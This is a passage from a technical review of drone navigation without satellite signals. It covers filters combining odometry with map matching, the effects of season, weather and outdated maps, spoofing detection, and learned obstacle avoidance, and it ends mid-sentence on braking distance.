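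Zhang and Lu tested how much learning contributes by adding a network's motion estimates to an odometry system and changing nothing else. Across four recordings, the mean position error changed by 0.2%. Giving the network five times as much weight raised the error by 8.2%. Calibration had a much larger effect. Letting the software re-estimate how the camera was mounted relative to the inertial sensor raised the original system's mean position error by 45.7%, but changed its error over short stretches by less than 2%. A system can therefore look accurate over short stretches and still have a large position error overall. The study covers only one network, and others may contribute more.

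Odometry alone is still not reliable enough for long flights. In *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage*, Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj (2026) tested five camera-only SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) systems, four of them learned, on video from cameras pointing straight down. SLAM systems build a map as they fly and use it for loop closure. On five short flights at 110 to 120 metres, the best system had a mean error of 0.53% of the path length. On simulated routes of 57 to 84 kilometres over three cities, errors ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 kilometres, except for one run with an error of 31 metres. On real helicopter recordings of 28 and 37 kilometres, no system produced a usable path.

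The researchers measured these errors after rotating, shifting and rescaling each estimated path to fit the true one, which a drone in flight cannot do. But the city videos compressed each route into 100 seconds, and none of the systems had an inertial sensor. Loop closure did not correct the errors. One system missed returns to the same place, and another matched two images as the same place when they were taken 323 metres apart.

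Spagnolo and colleagues conclude that reliable navigation will probably need absolute position from reference images, along with inertial sensing and altimetry. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), which describes the winning entry in an autonomous flight competition, likewise finds that odometry-only systems accumulate excessive drift.

### Combining odometry with the map

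The usual way to combine the two is a Bayesian filter. It keeps a probability for every pose under consideration, together called the belief, and revises the belief in three steps. First it moves the belief according to the odometry $u_k$ and spreads it out a little to allow for odometry error:

$$\bar p_k(x)=\sum_{x'} p(x\mid u_k,x')\,p_{k-1}(x').$$

It then weights each pose $x$ by the likelihood of the camera image $I_k$ at that pose, given the map $M$, and divides by the total $\eta_k$ so that the probabilities again add up to one:

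$$p_k(x)=\frac{1}{\eta_k}\,p(I_k\mid x,M)\,\bar p_k(x).$$

Suppose two road junctions match the first image equally well, so each has a probability of 0.5. The drone flies 200 metres east, and the filter moves both candidates by that much. The next image shows a railway line, which the map shows east of only one junction. If the likelihoods of this image at the two candidates are 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which normalise to 0.9 and 0.1. The filter needs the 200-metre displacement to link the railway line to the correct junction.

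The same arithmetic shows how many images a lost drone needs. On a map with a million 10-metre cells, and with the heading known from a compass, the odds on the right cell start at about one to a million. Let each image be ten times as likely at the right cell as at a wrong one. After $n$ independent images,

$$\text{odds} = 10^{-6}\times 10^{n}.$$

After six images the odds are even. After eight they are 100 to 1, a belief of 99%.

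This works only if each image adds new evidence. Suppose the drone hovers over a roundabout and takes eight pictures. The first raises the odds to one in 100,000. The other seven show the same roundabout, so they match the same places as the first, and the correct odds hardly change. Software that multiplies the odds by ten for each picture still arrives at 99%, overstating the odds by a factor of ten million.

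Flying farther does not always help, since successive images of a large pine forest may also look nearly the same. A designer can space the images further apart or give each one less weight. For example, taking the square root of every likelihood ratio doubles the number of images needed from eight to 16.

### Particles and grids

A computer cannot store a probability for every possible pose, so a particle filter approximates the probabilities with thousands of guesses, called particles, each with its own position and heading. It moves the particles according to the odometry, adds some random error, and weights each one by how well the camera image fits its pose. It then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. This saves computation because the particles gather around the poses that best fit the evidence.

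Such a filter can miss the true position in two ways. It may start with no particle nearby. Spreading 40,000 particles over 100 square kilometres puts one in every 50-metre square, but if they are divided among 60 headings, only one in every 390-metre square has roughly the right heading. The filter may also drop good particles later, for instance while the drone crosses land where loggers have felled the forest since the map was made, and the copying step cannot bring them back.

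A point mass filter divides the map into a fixed grid and stores a probability for each heading in each cell. Kinnari, Renzulli and colleagues (2022), in *LSVL*, chose this method because it always covers the whole map, takes the same time at every update and always gives the same answer for the same data. But it needs a lot of memory. Their stored map descriptors for 100 square kilometres took up 3.5 to 55.9 gigabytes.

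The grid contains the drone's true position as long as the drone stays within the map, but the filter can still assign that position almost no probability. An outdated map can cause this by lowering the weight of the correct cell in image after image. Odometry can also cause it if its error is larger than the filter allows for, because the filter then moves probability to the wrong cells. In a test on a real drone, Kinnari and colleagues saw position errors over uniformly coloured ground, where the scale and rotation of the odometry drifted in a way their noise model did not cover.

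### LSVL's search of 100 square kilometres

LSVL addressed the wake-up problem, in which a drone starts with no estimate of its position on a large map. It divided the map into 10-metre cells and heading into 6-degree steps, giving 60 million combinations of position and heading for 100 square kilometres. A network reduced a 100-by-100-metre patch of ground from the camera image to a descriptor of 8 to 128 numbers, and the filter compared this descriptor with the one stored for each combination.

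The researchers tested it on eight drone flights over forest, farmland, a lake and some houses in Sweden. The flights were 4.1 to 6.8 kilometres long, at heights of 53 to 92 metres. Three took place in January, while the map showed the area in summer. Five of the eight followed the same route in different seasons or at different heights, so the test covers only four routes.

The images were real, but the recordings lacked inertial and compass data, so the researchers simulated odometry with a typical error of 5% of the distance travelled and a compass with a typical error of 3 degrees. They also used the true camera motion to flatten the tilted images. Real odometry with persistent scale errors would be harder to handle than the simulated random noise.

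The filter updated its belief roughly every 50 metres. It counted as converged when the belief's standard deviation around the estimated position fell below 100 metres. The table shows some of the variants, which differ in descriptor length and the design of the network's last layers. It also includes abBRIEF, an older hand-designed descriptor that the researchers ran in the same filter.

| Method | Flights converged | Updates needed | Mean error afterwards |
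|---|---|---|---|
| LSVL, 128 numbers | 8 of 8 | 23.2 | 12.6 m |
| LSVL, 16 numbers, capsule layers | 8 of 8 | 35.2 | 12.8 m |
| LSVL, 8 numbers, capsule layers | 8 of 8 | 44.4 | 18.3 m |
| LSVL, 8 numbers, ordinary layers | 7 of 8 | 43.0 | 18.7 m |
| LSVL, 128 numbers, simpler weighting | 7 of 8 | 62.3 | 11.2 m |
| abBRIEF | 5 of 8 | 63.8 | 4,112 m |

The seven variants behind the paper's main result turned descriptor distances into probabilities by measuring how often true and false matches in satellite images lay at each distance. Their error was 12.6 to 18.7 metres after 23.2 to 44.4 updates, and six of the seven converged on every flight. The simpler weighting, which lowered a cell's weight in proportion to distance, needed 56 to 65 updates.

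At 50 metres per update, the drone had to fly 1.2 to 2.2 kilometres before it could determine its position. If each image had supplied a factor of ten in evidence, eight images covering 400 metres would have been enough, so a typical image over this countryside probably supplied much less. The filter also treats successive patches as independent, although each is 100 metres wide and shares about half its ground with the next on a straight course.

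Kinnari and colleagues propose monitoring the belief spread and restarting the search if it stays wide. This can reveal that the drone is lost, but it can miss a false fix. On five flights, the abBRIEF filter had a spread below 100 metres, but its position was wrong by 4 kilometres on average. LSVL did not fail in this way on the flights reported, but eight flights over four routes are too few to show that it rarely would.

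On a smaller map of about 6 square kilometres, a drone's small onboard computer finished each update before the next was due. An update took 3.15 seconds, and the drone took 8 seconds to fly the 40 metres between updates.

### SWA-PF and matching by type of ground

*SWA-PF* (Yuan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) returns to particles. It uses one network to label each part of the drone image as roof, wall, road, vegetation and so on, and another to label the satellite map in a similar way. A particle gets a high weight if roofs in the image lie near buildings on the map, roads lie near roads, and so on. The labels ignore colour and fine texture, so an older or blurrier map should do less harm. Halving the map's resolution hardly changed the error.

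The filter also estimates altitude, which LSVL does not. It used 5,000 particles for flights at a constant 200 metres and 40,000 for a flight between 150 and 500 metres over an area 2 kilometres square. On one constant-height route, the root-mean-square error was 6.57 metres, and 97.4% of positions (apparently 74 out of 76) were within 10 metres. The particles converged after 7 seconds of computing on a desktop graphics card.

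On the same route, a network that located each image separately had a median error of 14 metres but a root-mean-square error of 66 metres, even though it only had to search near the true position. A few very large errors would produce that gap, and a filter can suppress them by checking each image against the drone's earlier motion. The comparison does not show how much the filter helps, because the two systems also match images differently.

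All the flights were in and around Hangzhou, mostly over university campuses, and the labelling networks were trained on images of similar areas. The method struggles when buildings or vegetation fill most of the view because, for example, an image showing only treetops has a single label that matches every wooded area on the map.

### Handing over from satellites to vision

Most drones will start with good satellite signals and lose them on the way, so they don't have to search 100 square kilometres. Their filter can be simpler. The extended Kalman filter keeps one best position and a measure of its uncertainty instead of a probability for every cell. When a new position $z$ arrives, the filter moves its estimate $x$ towards it:

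$$x \leftarrow x + K(z-x),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the estimate and $R$ that of the new measurement, here in one direction only. As satellite signals degrade, the filter can raise $R$ for them, and odometry and map matches gradually take over. Xavier, Shiguemori and Maximo, in *OPsCV*, built a system that switches in this way to learned inertial odometry and map fixes. They report better positions than the drone's own navigation system on real flight data without satellite positioning. But they simulated the map-matching module, so the result depends on how realistic its simulated errors were.

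The odometry should already be running when the jamming starts, because the filter can use satellite positions while they are still good to estimate the sensor biases, scale and heading. Zhang and Lu found that the software could refine a reasonable starting calibration but did not reliably recover from a bad one.

Spoofing is harder to handle because the false position arrives with every sign of good quality. The filter can compare it with its own prediction and reject it if

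$$\frac{|z-x|}{\sqrt{P+R}} > 3.$$

Suppose the drone has flown 1 kilometre on odometry with a 1% error, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the receiver reports an accuracy of 3 metres. The limit is then 31 metres, so the filter rejects a false position 100 metres away but accepts one 20 metres away.

An attacker can exploit this by moving the false position 1 metre further each second. Each new position is close enough to the prediction that the filter accepts it, and the next prediction starts from the shifted estimate. To detect this, the system has to compare satellite positions with odometry that those positions have not corrected. But when a drone flies at 10 metres per second, odometry with a 1% error drifts by 0.1 metres per second, so an attacker who shifts the false position no faster than that stays hidden. After an hour, the drone would be 360 metres off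 course. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists inertial drift and the need for visible features as limits of this defence, and describes stealthy spoofing as particularly hard to detect.

Map matches close most of this gap because their error does not grow with distance. If they are accurate to 15 metres, a satellite position 360 metres away stands out. However, the comparison does not show which of the two is wrong, so a false map match may lead the system to reject a correct satellite position. Odometry can show which is wrong when one of them has just jumped, but it helps little when they have drifted apart slowly.

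*Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment* (García Samartín, Ferrero Micó and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a drone loses in the handover. The system, from the Spanish company GMV, combines satellite positions, an inertial sensor, learned visual odometry and map matching in an extended Kalman filter. The tests used hardware connected to a simulator, routes of about 5 to 6.5 kilometres, a level camera, flat ground and clear weather. The table gives root-mean-square position errors.

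| Sensors | All tests | 1,000 m altitude | 1,500 m | 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and inertial | 15.1 m | 14.1 m | 15.1 m | 17.7 m |
| Satellite, inertial and camera | 16.3 m | 13.4 m | 18.1 m | 16.4 m |
| Inertial and camera | 32.1 m | 23.2 m | 28.4 m | 44.4 m |

Without satellites, the error roughly doubled from 15 metres. This comparison may make the camera look better than it is, because satellite navigation with clear signals is usually accurate to a few metres. Part of the 15 metres may be steering error, since the paper measures against the intended flight plan. Adding the camera to working satellite navigation brought no overall benefit.

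García Samartín and colleagues attribute much of the error without satellites to occasional large errors, which they link to wrong matches over ground with little texture. The error did not build up steadily over the flight, as it would with drift. Their filter was meant to reject measurements from wrong matches or give them less weight, and they name better outlier rejection as the main improvement needed.

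### How one false fix spoils the next good one

A single false fix can cause a lasting error if the matcher understates its uncertainty. Suppose the drone has flown 2 kilometres since its last fix, and its position estimate is exactly right but has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The matcher then wrongly places the drone on the next street, 50 metres away, with a reported standard deviation of 2 metres. The difference is 2.5 times the combined standard deviation, so the fix passes the test. $K$ is 0.99, so the filter moves its estimate by 49.5 metres and reduces its stated uncertainty to 2 metres.

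A hundred metres further on, the matcher finds the right street. The new position is more than 16 standard deviations from the estimate, so the filter rejects it and keeps the false position. It will keep rejecting correct fixes until accumulated drift widens its uncertainty enough to accept them, which takes about 1.6 kilometres at 1% drift.

Raising $R$ for map matches reduces the damage from false fixes, but it also makes correct fixes less useful. A filter with a grid or particles can keep both streets as candidates until later images separate them. A system with a Kalman filter can hold back a new fix until two or three more from different ground agree with it. It can also treat a run of rejected fixes as a sign that its estimate is wrong. Waiting delays corrections, and lookalike streets can still produce several false fixes that agree.

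## Season, weather, light and outdated maps

The map image and the camera image come from different days, and often from different seasons or years. The same ground may look different, for example under snow, or it may have changed, as when loggers have felled a wood. Training can teach a network to match a snow-covered field to a green one, but it can't enable the network to find trees that have been felled since the map image was taken.

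### Changed appearance and changed ground

Low sun adds patterns of light and dark that the map lacks. A 15-metre house casts a 9-metre shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and a 56-metre shadow at 15 degrees, and a matcher may pick points along the shadow's edge. When leaves fall, a tree crown that looked solid from above becomes thin branches with the ground showing through. Fog lowers contrast more over longer distances, so a slanting view loses more contrast than a vertical one. At night the camera needs longer exposures, which blur the image, and street lamps create bright patches that are missing from a daytime map.

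Snow hides the texture of the ground. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a robot along six routes in a Quebec forest for 12 months and recorded 64 kilometres of data. The share of points that the tracking system ORB-SLAM3 found in the lower half of the image, where the ground is close enough to show forward motion well, fell from 56% in summer to 1.8% in winter. For another system, cuVSLAM, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%, and its error in distance travelled rose above 7% on winter images with few points. Ploughed roads and old vehicle tracks gave both systems some features to track. Snow can therefore degrade odometry at the same time as map matching, when the drone needs one to make up for the other. These images come from a forward-facing camera near the ground, so the numbers do not apply directly to a drone looking down on treetops and roads.

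Deep snow also changes the shape of the ground. The robot tilted as it climbed snowbanks, which changed its sensors' view. A metre of snow hardly changes the geometry viewed from a drone at 100 metres, but it hides kerbs, paths and low walls.

Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, derive when an outdated map still helps. Let $p$ be the drone's true position and $p+\Delta$ a wrong one. On average, one image adds this much evidence for the true position:

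$$D(p,\Delta)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(W_p\,\|\,M_{p+\Delta}\bigr)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(W_p\,\|\,M_p\bigr).$$

Here $W_p$ is the distribution of images the camera actually takes at $p$, and $M_q$ is the distribution the filter predicts from the map at position $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how badly one distribution predicts another. The formula takes the terrain's distinctiveness (how badly the map's prediction for a wrong position fits the view at $p$) and subtracts the map's staleness (how badly its prediction for $p$ fits that view).

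Suppose distinctiveness is 2.3 and staleness is 0.5. Each image then typically multiplies the odds on the true position by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. If felling raises staleness to 3 and distinctiveness stays the same, the factor drops to $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.5, so more images make the filter more confident in a wrong position. Flying a detour to gather evidence does not help if the map is equally wrong along the detour.

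Gao and colleagues tested the effect of outdated maps with a simulated drone that had to reach a known goal from an unknown starting point, without inertial odometry. Their particle filter failed in 9% of runs on maps with mild changes and in 40% of runs over disaster areas with destroyed buildings. A pipeline that kept only one position estimate failed in 49% of runs with mild changes and 92% over disaster areas. The mild-change and disaster tests used different places, so destruction may not explain the whole difference. No experiment seems to have measured the effect of felled forest or new buildings separately.

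### Winter images on a summer map

The test in *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of season. Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki, who also worked on LSVL, trained a network to compare two squares of ground, each 96 metres wide. One comes from the drone image, flattened to a view from above, and the other from the map at a candidate pose. The network gives the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1, which a particle filter turns into a weight.

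The training data consisted of satellite images of 18 areas, each photographed on 3 to 15 occasions. Matching pairs showed the same ground on different dates, and non-matching pairs showed two different places.

The researchers simulated flights over one urban and one non-urban area, each about 4.8 by 3 kilometres. Over each area, they ran 100 flights with summer images and 100 with winter images, always with a summer map. Each flight supplied 100 images about 100 metres apart. They gave the filter the starting point to within a 100-metre square but no information about the heading.

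They compared the network with six alternatives:

- image correlation, a classical measure
- mutual information, another classical measure
- the hand-designed method from their own earlier work
- an existing network by Samano and colleagues
- the same network design retrained on the new satellite data
- their own network trained without winter images

The full network converged faster than all six, and its errors varied less between flights. Image correlation had a lower median error only on summer images over the city. Leaving winter images out of training slowed convergence and increased the error, and Samano's design improved when it was retrained on the varied data. Both results suggest that much of the robustness to season came from the training images rather than the network's design.

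Kinnari and colleagues report the median error and the range that covers 90% of flights, but not how many flights ended at a wrong position, so the test does not give a failure rate for winter. The test is also weaker evidence about winter in general than 400 flights might suggest, because all 100 winter flights over each area used the same winter photograph, with the same snow cover and light.

The simulated drone images were cut from overhead photographs, so they lacked the slanting view of a real camera. The researchers therefore also used recordings from three real flights in Sweden in October and November 2019. The flights covered 4.1 to 6.9 kilometres at a height of about 90 metres, and the camera's average tilt was 51 to 61 degrees from straight down. After 2 kilometres, the mean errors against a summer map were 26.5, 29.1 and 30.6 metres.

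These flights tested autumn conditions but not winter ones. The trees had autumn colours on one flight and bare branches on the other two. On the flight with autumn colours, the network trained without winter images converged faster than the one trained with them, so adding seasons to the training data does not help on every flight.

On all three flights, the error before convergence was larger than in 90% of the simulated flights. Tall trees are the likely cause. When software flattens an image taken at 51 degrees from vertical, a 20-metre tree is smeared over about 25 metres of ground, a quarter of the width of the square that the network compares. Similarity scores were least reliable over forest, even at the true position. The researchers used the true position and an elevation model to flatten the images, and a drone without satellite signals would flatten them less accurately. The camera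 angle, not the season, therefore seems to have caused the main failure in these flights.

### Simulated weather and a two-year-old map

*PiLoT v2* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks a drone's pose from one video frame to the next. It uses the last pose to cut the matching piece out of an aerial photograph with elevation data, then adjusts the pose until learned features in that piece and the new frame line up. To allow for errors in the last pose, it tries 1,210 starting poses, up to 10 metres away along each map axis and up to 9 degrees off in heading. It also uses the direction of gravity and a laser measurement of distance to the ground.

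The table shows the share of frames in which the pose was outside the stated limits under six weather and light conditions. All the images are synthetic. The last column gives results for the OrthoLoC procedure with the eLoFTR matcher on the same maps.

| Condition | PiLoT v2, over 1 m or 1° | PiLoT v2, over 3 m or 3° | OrthoLoC, over 3 m or 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 27.5% | 0.20% | 1.11% |
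| Cloudy | 28.0% | 0.29% | 2.91% |
| Sunset | 29.0% | 0.27% | 3.09% |
| Rain | 17.8% | 0.00% | 0.29% |
| Fog | 32.1% | 0.28% | 3.55% |
| Night | 35.5% | 0.78% | 5.08% |

Both systems perform best in rain, which is hard to believe for real rain. The researchers sorted existing test sequences by weather, so the groups may also differ in scenery and flight path. An older system in the same comparison, PixLoc, exceeded the 3-metre limit in 20.5% of sunny frames but only 8.1% of night frames. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of weather, and it has no snow category. There seem to be no comparable failure rates from real drone flights in fog, rain or low sun.

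PiLoT v2 also ran on about 6,300 real images from Changsha, China, with a two-year gap between the map and the flights. The pose was off by more than 3 metres or 3 degrees in 15.0% of frames, and by more than 10 metres or 10 degrees in 1.4%. Whenever the error exceeded 20 metres or 20 degrees, the test restarted the system from the true pose. PiLoT v2 never needed a restart, while the OrthoLoC procedure needed 342 with eLoFTR and 14 with a slower matcher.

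This is good evidence that a system can keep tracking on a map that is two years old. It doesn't show that a lost drone could find its position on such a map, because the system starts close to the true pose. The Changsha images also combine changes in season, light and scenery, so the 1.4% failure rate doesn't isolate the effect of map age.

### Matching building outlines over Denver

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) presents another approach, a system that compares the arrangement of buildings below the drone with a public database of building outlines and does not use the map's appearance at all.

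A network marks the buildings in each image, and software stitches the results into a small map of the area flown over so far. The software joins the centres of neighbouring buildings into triangles. For each triangle and its three neighbours, it computes 32 numbers describing the angles, the perimeters and the shapes of the buildings at the corners. Each similar group of triangles in the database counts as a vote for a position. Votes from correct matches tend to agree, while those from wrong matches scatter over the city. Finally, the software checks how many buildings pair up at the most promising positions.

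The test covered seven flights in the Denver area, each 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres long and flown at a height of about 100 metres with the camera pointing straight down. A flight failed if the final position was more than 100 metres off. The table gives the number of failures out of seven. NetVLAD, a learned image descriptor, also received the compass heading. BRM compares the share of the ground that buildings cover.

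| Search radius | Building outlines | Same, simpler triangle data | NetVLAD | BRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 km | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 km | 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 km | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 km | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The largest radius covers about 452 square kilometres and up to 277,000 buildings. In successful flights, the final position estimate was 4 to 41 metres from the true position. With a 6-kilometre radius, the system needed an average of 49 selected images before its first-ranked position stayed correct, which could take up to about four minutes.

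Six of the seven flights had no snow, so the comparison mainly tests how well the methods cope with a larger search area. The seventh took place several days after a snowfall. The network mistook patches of snow for buildings, and these false buildings changed the triangles around them. The system found the right position, lost it and later found it again, ending 25 to 31 metres off at the three largest radii. Both failures at 12 kilometres were on snow-free flights. The one flight with snow shows how snow can cause errors, but it is too little data to estimate a failure rate.

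An outdated database causes the same kind of damage. In a large triangulation, each building is a corner of about six triangles on average, so one new or demolished building changes all of them and the descriptions of neighbouring triangles. Terlizzi and Fathian list missing and displaced outlines as a limitation of the method but did not test how many it can tolerate.

### Trains, cars and a forest robot

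Researchers have tested place recognition across seasons far more extensively on the ground. A standard test is Nordland, a set of videos filmed from the front of a train on a 728-kilometre line in Norway, once in each season. The system must match a frame from one season to the same place in another season's recording.

*AdaptVPR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the latest scores, for existing networks trained with additional artificial images. The table shows how often one of these networks, BoQ, made a wrong first choice after training with and without the added images.

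| Test | Conditions | Counts as correct | BoQ | BoQ with AdaptVPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordland | Winter images, summer map | Within 10 frames | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| Nordland, strict version | Summer images, winter map | Within 1 frame | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| SVOX | Rain, sun, snow, night and cloud combined | Within 25 m | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Tokyo 24/7 | Day and night | Within 25 m | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| SF-XL Night | Night | Within 25 m | 51.7% | 50.0% |

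CosPlace, a network from 2022, is wrong on 41.5% of the images in the ordinary Nordland test, so the progress since then is real. But the test's tolerance is generous. If the 27,592 frames are evenly spaced along the line, they are about 26 metres apart, and a match ten frames away, or about 260 metres, counts as correct. *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition* (2026) gives a spacing of about 39 metres for its selection of frames and accepts matches up to 1,990 metres away. *One Channel to Rule Them All* (2026) keeps only 3,975 frames per season. Nordland scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

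*Region Matters* (2026) points out that the train also passes every place on the same rails, so the viewpoint does not change. This makes Nordland a good test of seasonal change, but an easier one than a drone would face, because a drone may return at a different height and angle.

*DisPlace* (2026) breaks the results down by pairs of seasons. MegaLoc, a recent descriptor network, chose the wrong place for 30.0% of winter images on a summer map, 27.2% on an autumn map and 12.1% on a spring map. The spring rate may be lower because parts of the line still have snow then. MegaLoc also made errors without winter images, choosing the wrong place for 20.5% of summer images on an autumn map.

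The night results depend heavily on the test. SF-XL Night has a database of 2.8 million images, compared with about 76,000 for Tokyo 24/7, and its images also differ in viewpoint, so darkness alone does not explain its 50% failure rate. SVOX's 1.1% failure rate combines five conditions, and the rate in one of them could be much higher.

In the Quebec forest, Boxan and colleagues tested two camera systems with maps recorded in June, October and January, each paired with recordings from August, November and March. Neither system could follow the route in any of the nine combinations. Season can't be the only cause, because both failed even with the June map and the August recording. Other possible causes are that forest roads look alike and that both systems use hand-designed features. A system using lidar, which measures distances with a laser, worked in most combinations.

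### Remedies and where they fail

Training on varied seasons has the most direct evidence of any remedy, because performance fell when Kinnari and colleagues removed winter images from the training set. Real photographs of the same places in every season are scarce, so Chen and colleagues used an image generator to turn street photographs into snowy, rainy or night scenes. An automatic check rejected images in which the generator had altered the buildings or road layout, or had changed too little, which left 160,000 images.

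At least 19% of these images show snow, and nearly as many show night. The snow images probably contributed to the large gains on Nordland, but the gain on SF-XL Night was only 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points across four networks. The best mix was one artificial image to eight real ones, and using equal numbers of each lost much of the benefit. The automatic check can't guarantee that an altered image still shows the original place.

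Large pretrained image models can be used in an area without being trained on it. Gao and colleagues used one, AnyLoc, unchanged in their simulated flights. Such models cope with many changes of appearance but still confuse places that look alike. *Beyond Appearance* (Matheson, McShanag and colleagues, 2026) tested MegaLoc on repeated trips through a forest. With the acceptance threshold set just high enough to exclude every wrong match, MegaLoc found a position for only 50.9% of images. Comparing sequences of images raised this to 71.6%, while averaging the descriptors of successive images lowered it to 36.5%. Written descriptions of the scene and maps of tree trunks did not consistently improve the results. A robot in use would probably do worse, because its threshold has to be set before anyone knows which matches are wrong.

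Stable structures such as roads and buildings change less with the seasons than grass and trees do. But a network still has to recognise them in the camera image, so distribution shift can return at that step, as it did with the snow patches in Denver. The method also has few such structures to use over forest or open farmland, and it works less well when a disaster destroys the buildings. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) combines several kinds of lasting structure, but its tests use only synthetic data and do not yet cover ageing maps.

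Another option is to store several maps of the same place. *DisPlace* combines reference images from different seasons, and this worked better than using the best single season for all six descriptors and all four query seasons. *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) applies the idea to drones. It compares the camera image with map images from different dates and keeps the highest score for each place.

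Extra maps give both the right place and wrong places more chances to match. In the earlier example of a lost drone with 360 false candidates per image, four maps could produce up to 1,440. Extra maps also take up storage, and none of them shows a house built since the latest survey. According to *Beyond Paired Data* (2025), France renews its national aerial photographs every three to four years. Even if each new survey were available immediately, the latest photograph of a place would be one and a half to two years old on average.

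Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work in the dark. *ScalLoc* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches thermal video from a tilted camera to an ordinary satellite map. It reconstructs the scene in 3D from short stretches of video, aligns each stretch with the map and rejects poor alignments. Over 216 day and night flight paths with 28,112 images, the mean error was 27 metres, compared with 113 metres for the 3D reconstruction network alone.

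That mean combines day and night, so it does not give a failure rate for darkness. Thermal images often have little texture to track, and a flat map lacks the heights needed to interpret a slanting view. Around sunrise and sunset, many surfaces reach the same temperature, so the contrast between a road and the field beside it can almost disappear.

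## Avoiding obstacles in cluttered surroundings

Even a recent aerial map rarely shows wires or low branches, and a position accurate to 5 metres doesn't help a drone pass between two trees. A low-flying drone therefore has to detect obstacles with its own sensors and steer around them. This requires a direction to fly in but not an absolute position, so jamming affects obstacle avoidance less directly than it affects navigation.

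### From a depth image to a flight command

Most recent systems start with a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. A stereo camera computes these distances by finding the same detail in two images taken side by side and measuring how far it shifts between them. Closer objects shift more.

Conventional software uses the drone's estimated motion to align successive depth images and combine them into a 3D grid of free and occupied cells. A planner searches the grid for a clear path, and a controller follows it. Engineers can inspect each step, and the grid retains obstacles that have left the camera's view. But drift in the motion estimate puts obstacles in the wrong cells, and each step adds delay.

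A learned policy is a network that replaces some or all of these steps. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021), the network receives a depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction. It outputs three possible paths for the next second, each with a score for estimated collision risk. Software fits smooth curves to the paths and picks one with a low score, which a conventional controller follows. The drone's computer takes 42 milliseconds to choose a path, so it can choose a new one about 24 times a second.

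Other policies output commands directly instead of planning a path. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, shrink the depth image to 16 by 12 pixels and feed it to a small network with memory, which outputs the desired thrust. According to the supplement to the published version, *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025), the network takes less than 4 milliseconds per image on the drone's small 21-dollar computer.

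### Training in simulation

Researchers train these policies in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Loquercio and colleagues trained a network to imitate a planner that had a complete 3D model of the simulated surroundings. For each situation, the planner sampled 50,000 paths, which is far too slow to do in flight, and kept the three best. The network had to predict these three from the depth image. Predicting only one path works less well, because if one good path passes a tree on the left and another on the right, their average runs into the trunk.

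The researchers also let the partly trained network fly and had the planner find good paths from wherever the network ended up, so the training data included situations caused by the network's own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without a planner to copy. The network tries out commands, and training makes those that lead to higher rewards more likely. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) show that the success rate depends heavily on the reward. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal leads drones into U-shaped obstacles, because the way out leads away from the goal. With this reward, 35% of 400 simulated flights at 5 metres per second succeeded. Rewarding progress along the shortest obstacle-free route raised the success rate to 68%, and adding a reward for keeping a safe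 distance from obstacles raised it to 94%.

A safety filter that corrects the policy's commands in flight brought the figure to 100%. If $r$ is the vector from the drone to the nearest obstacle point, the filter defines $B=\lVert r\rVert^2-r_{\text{safe}}^2$, which is positive as long as the drone keeps its safety distance $r_{\text{safe}}$. It then makes the smallest change to the commanded acceleration that satisfies

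$$\ddot B+\alpha_1\dot B+\alpha_0 B\ge 0.$$

The condition becomes stricter as the drone gets closer or approaches faster, and the constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set how early the filter intervenes. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the obstacle appears in the depth image and the drone can produce the required acceleration. At 9 metres per second, only 47.5% of flights succeeded even with the filter.

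Zhang, Hu and colleagues made training more efficient by using a differentiable simulator. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds by trial which commands work better. A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change in thrust now would change the distance to a tree a second later, and training uses this gradient to adjust the network. Their method needed about a tenth as many simulated steps as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

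The researchers penalise flying at the wrong speed, getting too close to obstacles and moving jerkily. The main obstacle penalty is

$$v_c\,\max(1-d,0)^2,$$

where $d$ is the clearance in metres and $v_c$ the speed of approach. At 5 metres per second, the penalty is 0.05 with 90 centimetres of clearance and 1.25 with 50 centimetres.

An early command affects every later position, so its gradient can grow until training becomes unstable. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the gradient by $e^{-0.92t}$, which leaves 40% of it after one second and 6% after three. This also reduces the penalty on a command for approaching a tree that was still out of the camera's range.

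### Stopping or swerving in time

No training method can remove the limits set by physics. A drone that flies at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $t$ and brakes at $a$ needs a distance of

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

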